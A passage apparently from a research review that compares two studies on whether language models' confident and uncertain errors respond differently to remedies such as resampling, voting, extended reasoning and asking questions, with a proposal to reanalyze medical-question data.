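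Alkiek and colleagues and Luo and colleagues come closest to testing whether confident and uncertain errors need different remedies. Alkiek and colleagues controlled for resampling but sorted questions only by how many samples were right. Luo and colleagues sorted by both correctness and agreement but had no resampling control. Their results also differ on how well remedies that add no new facts work. In the first study, voting and thinking fixed few always-wrong questions in medicine and law, while in the second, asking questions appeared to help with some confident errors in mathematics.

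The subject matter may explain some of this difference. A model can sometimes find an arithmetic mistake by redoing the problem, but it can't work out which medical test comes first if it never learned the relevant fact. The missing control may explain the rest. Reanalyzing the medical study's data could partly settle this without sampling the original questions again, because the five initial answers to each question already show which of the always-wrong questions got the same answer all five times.
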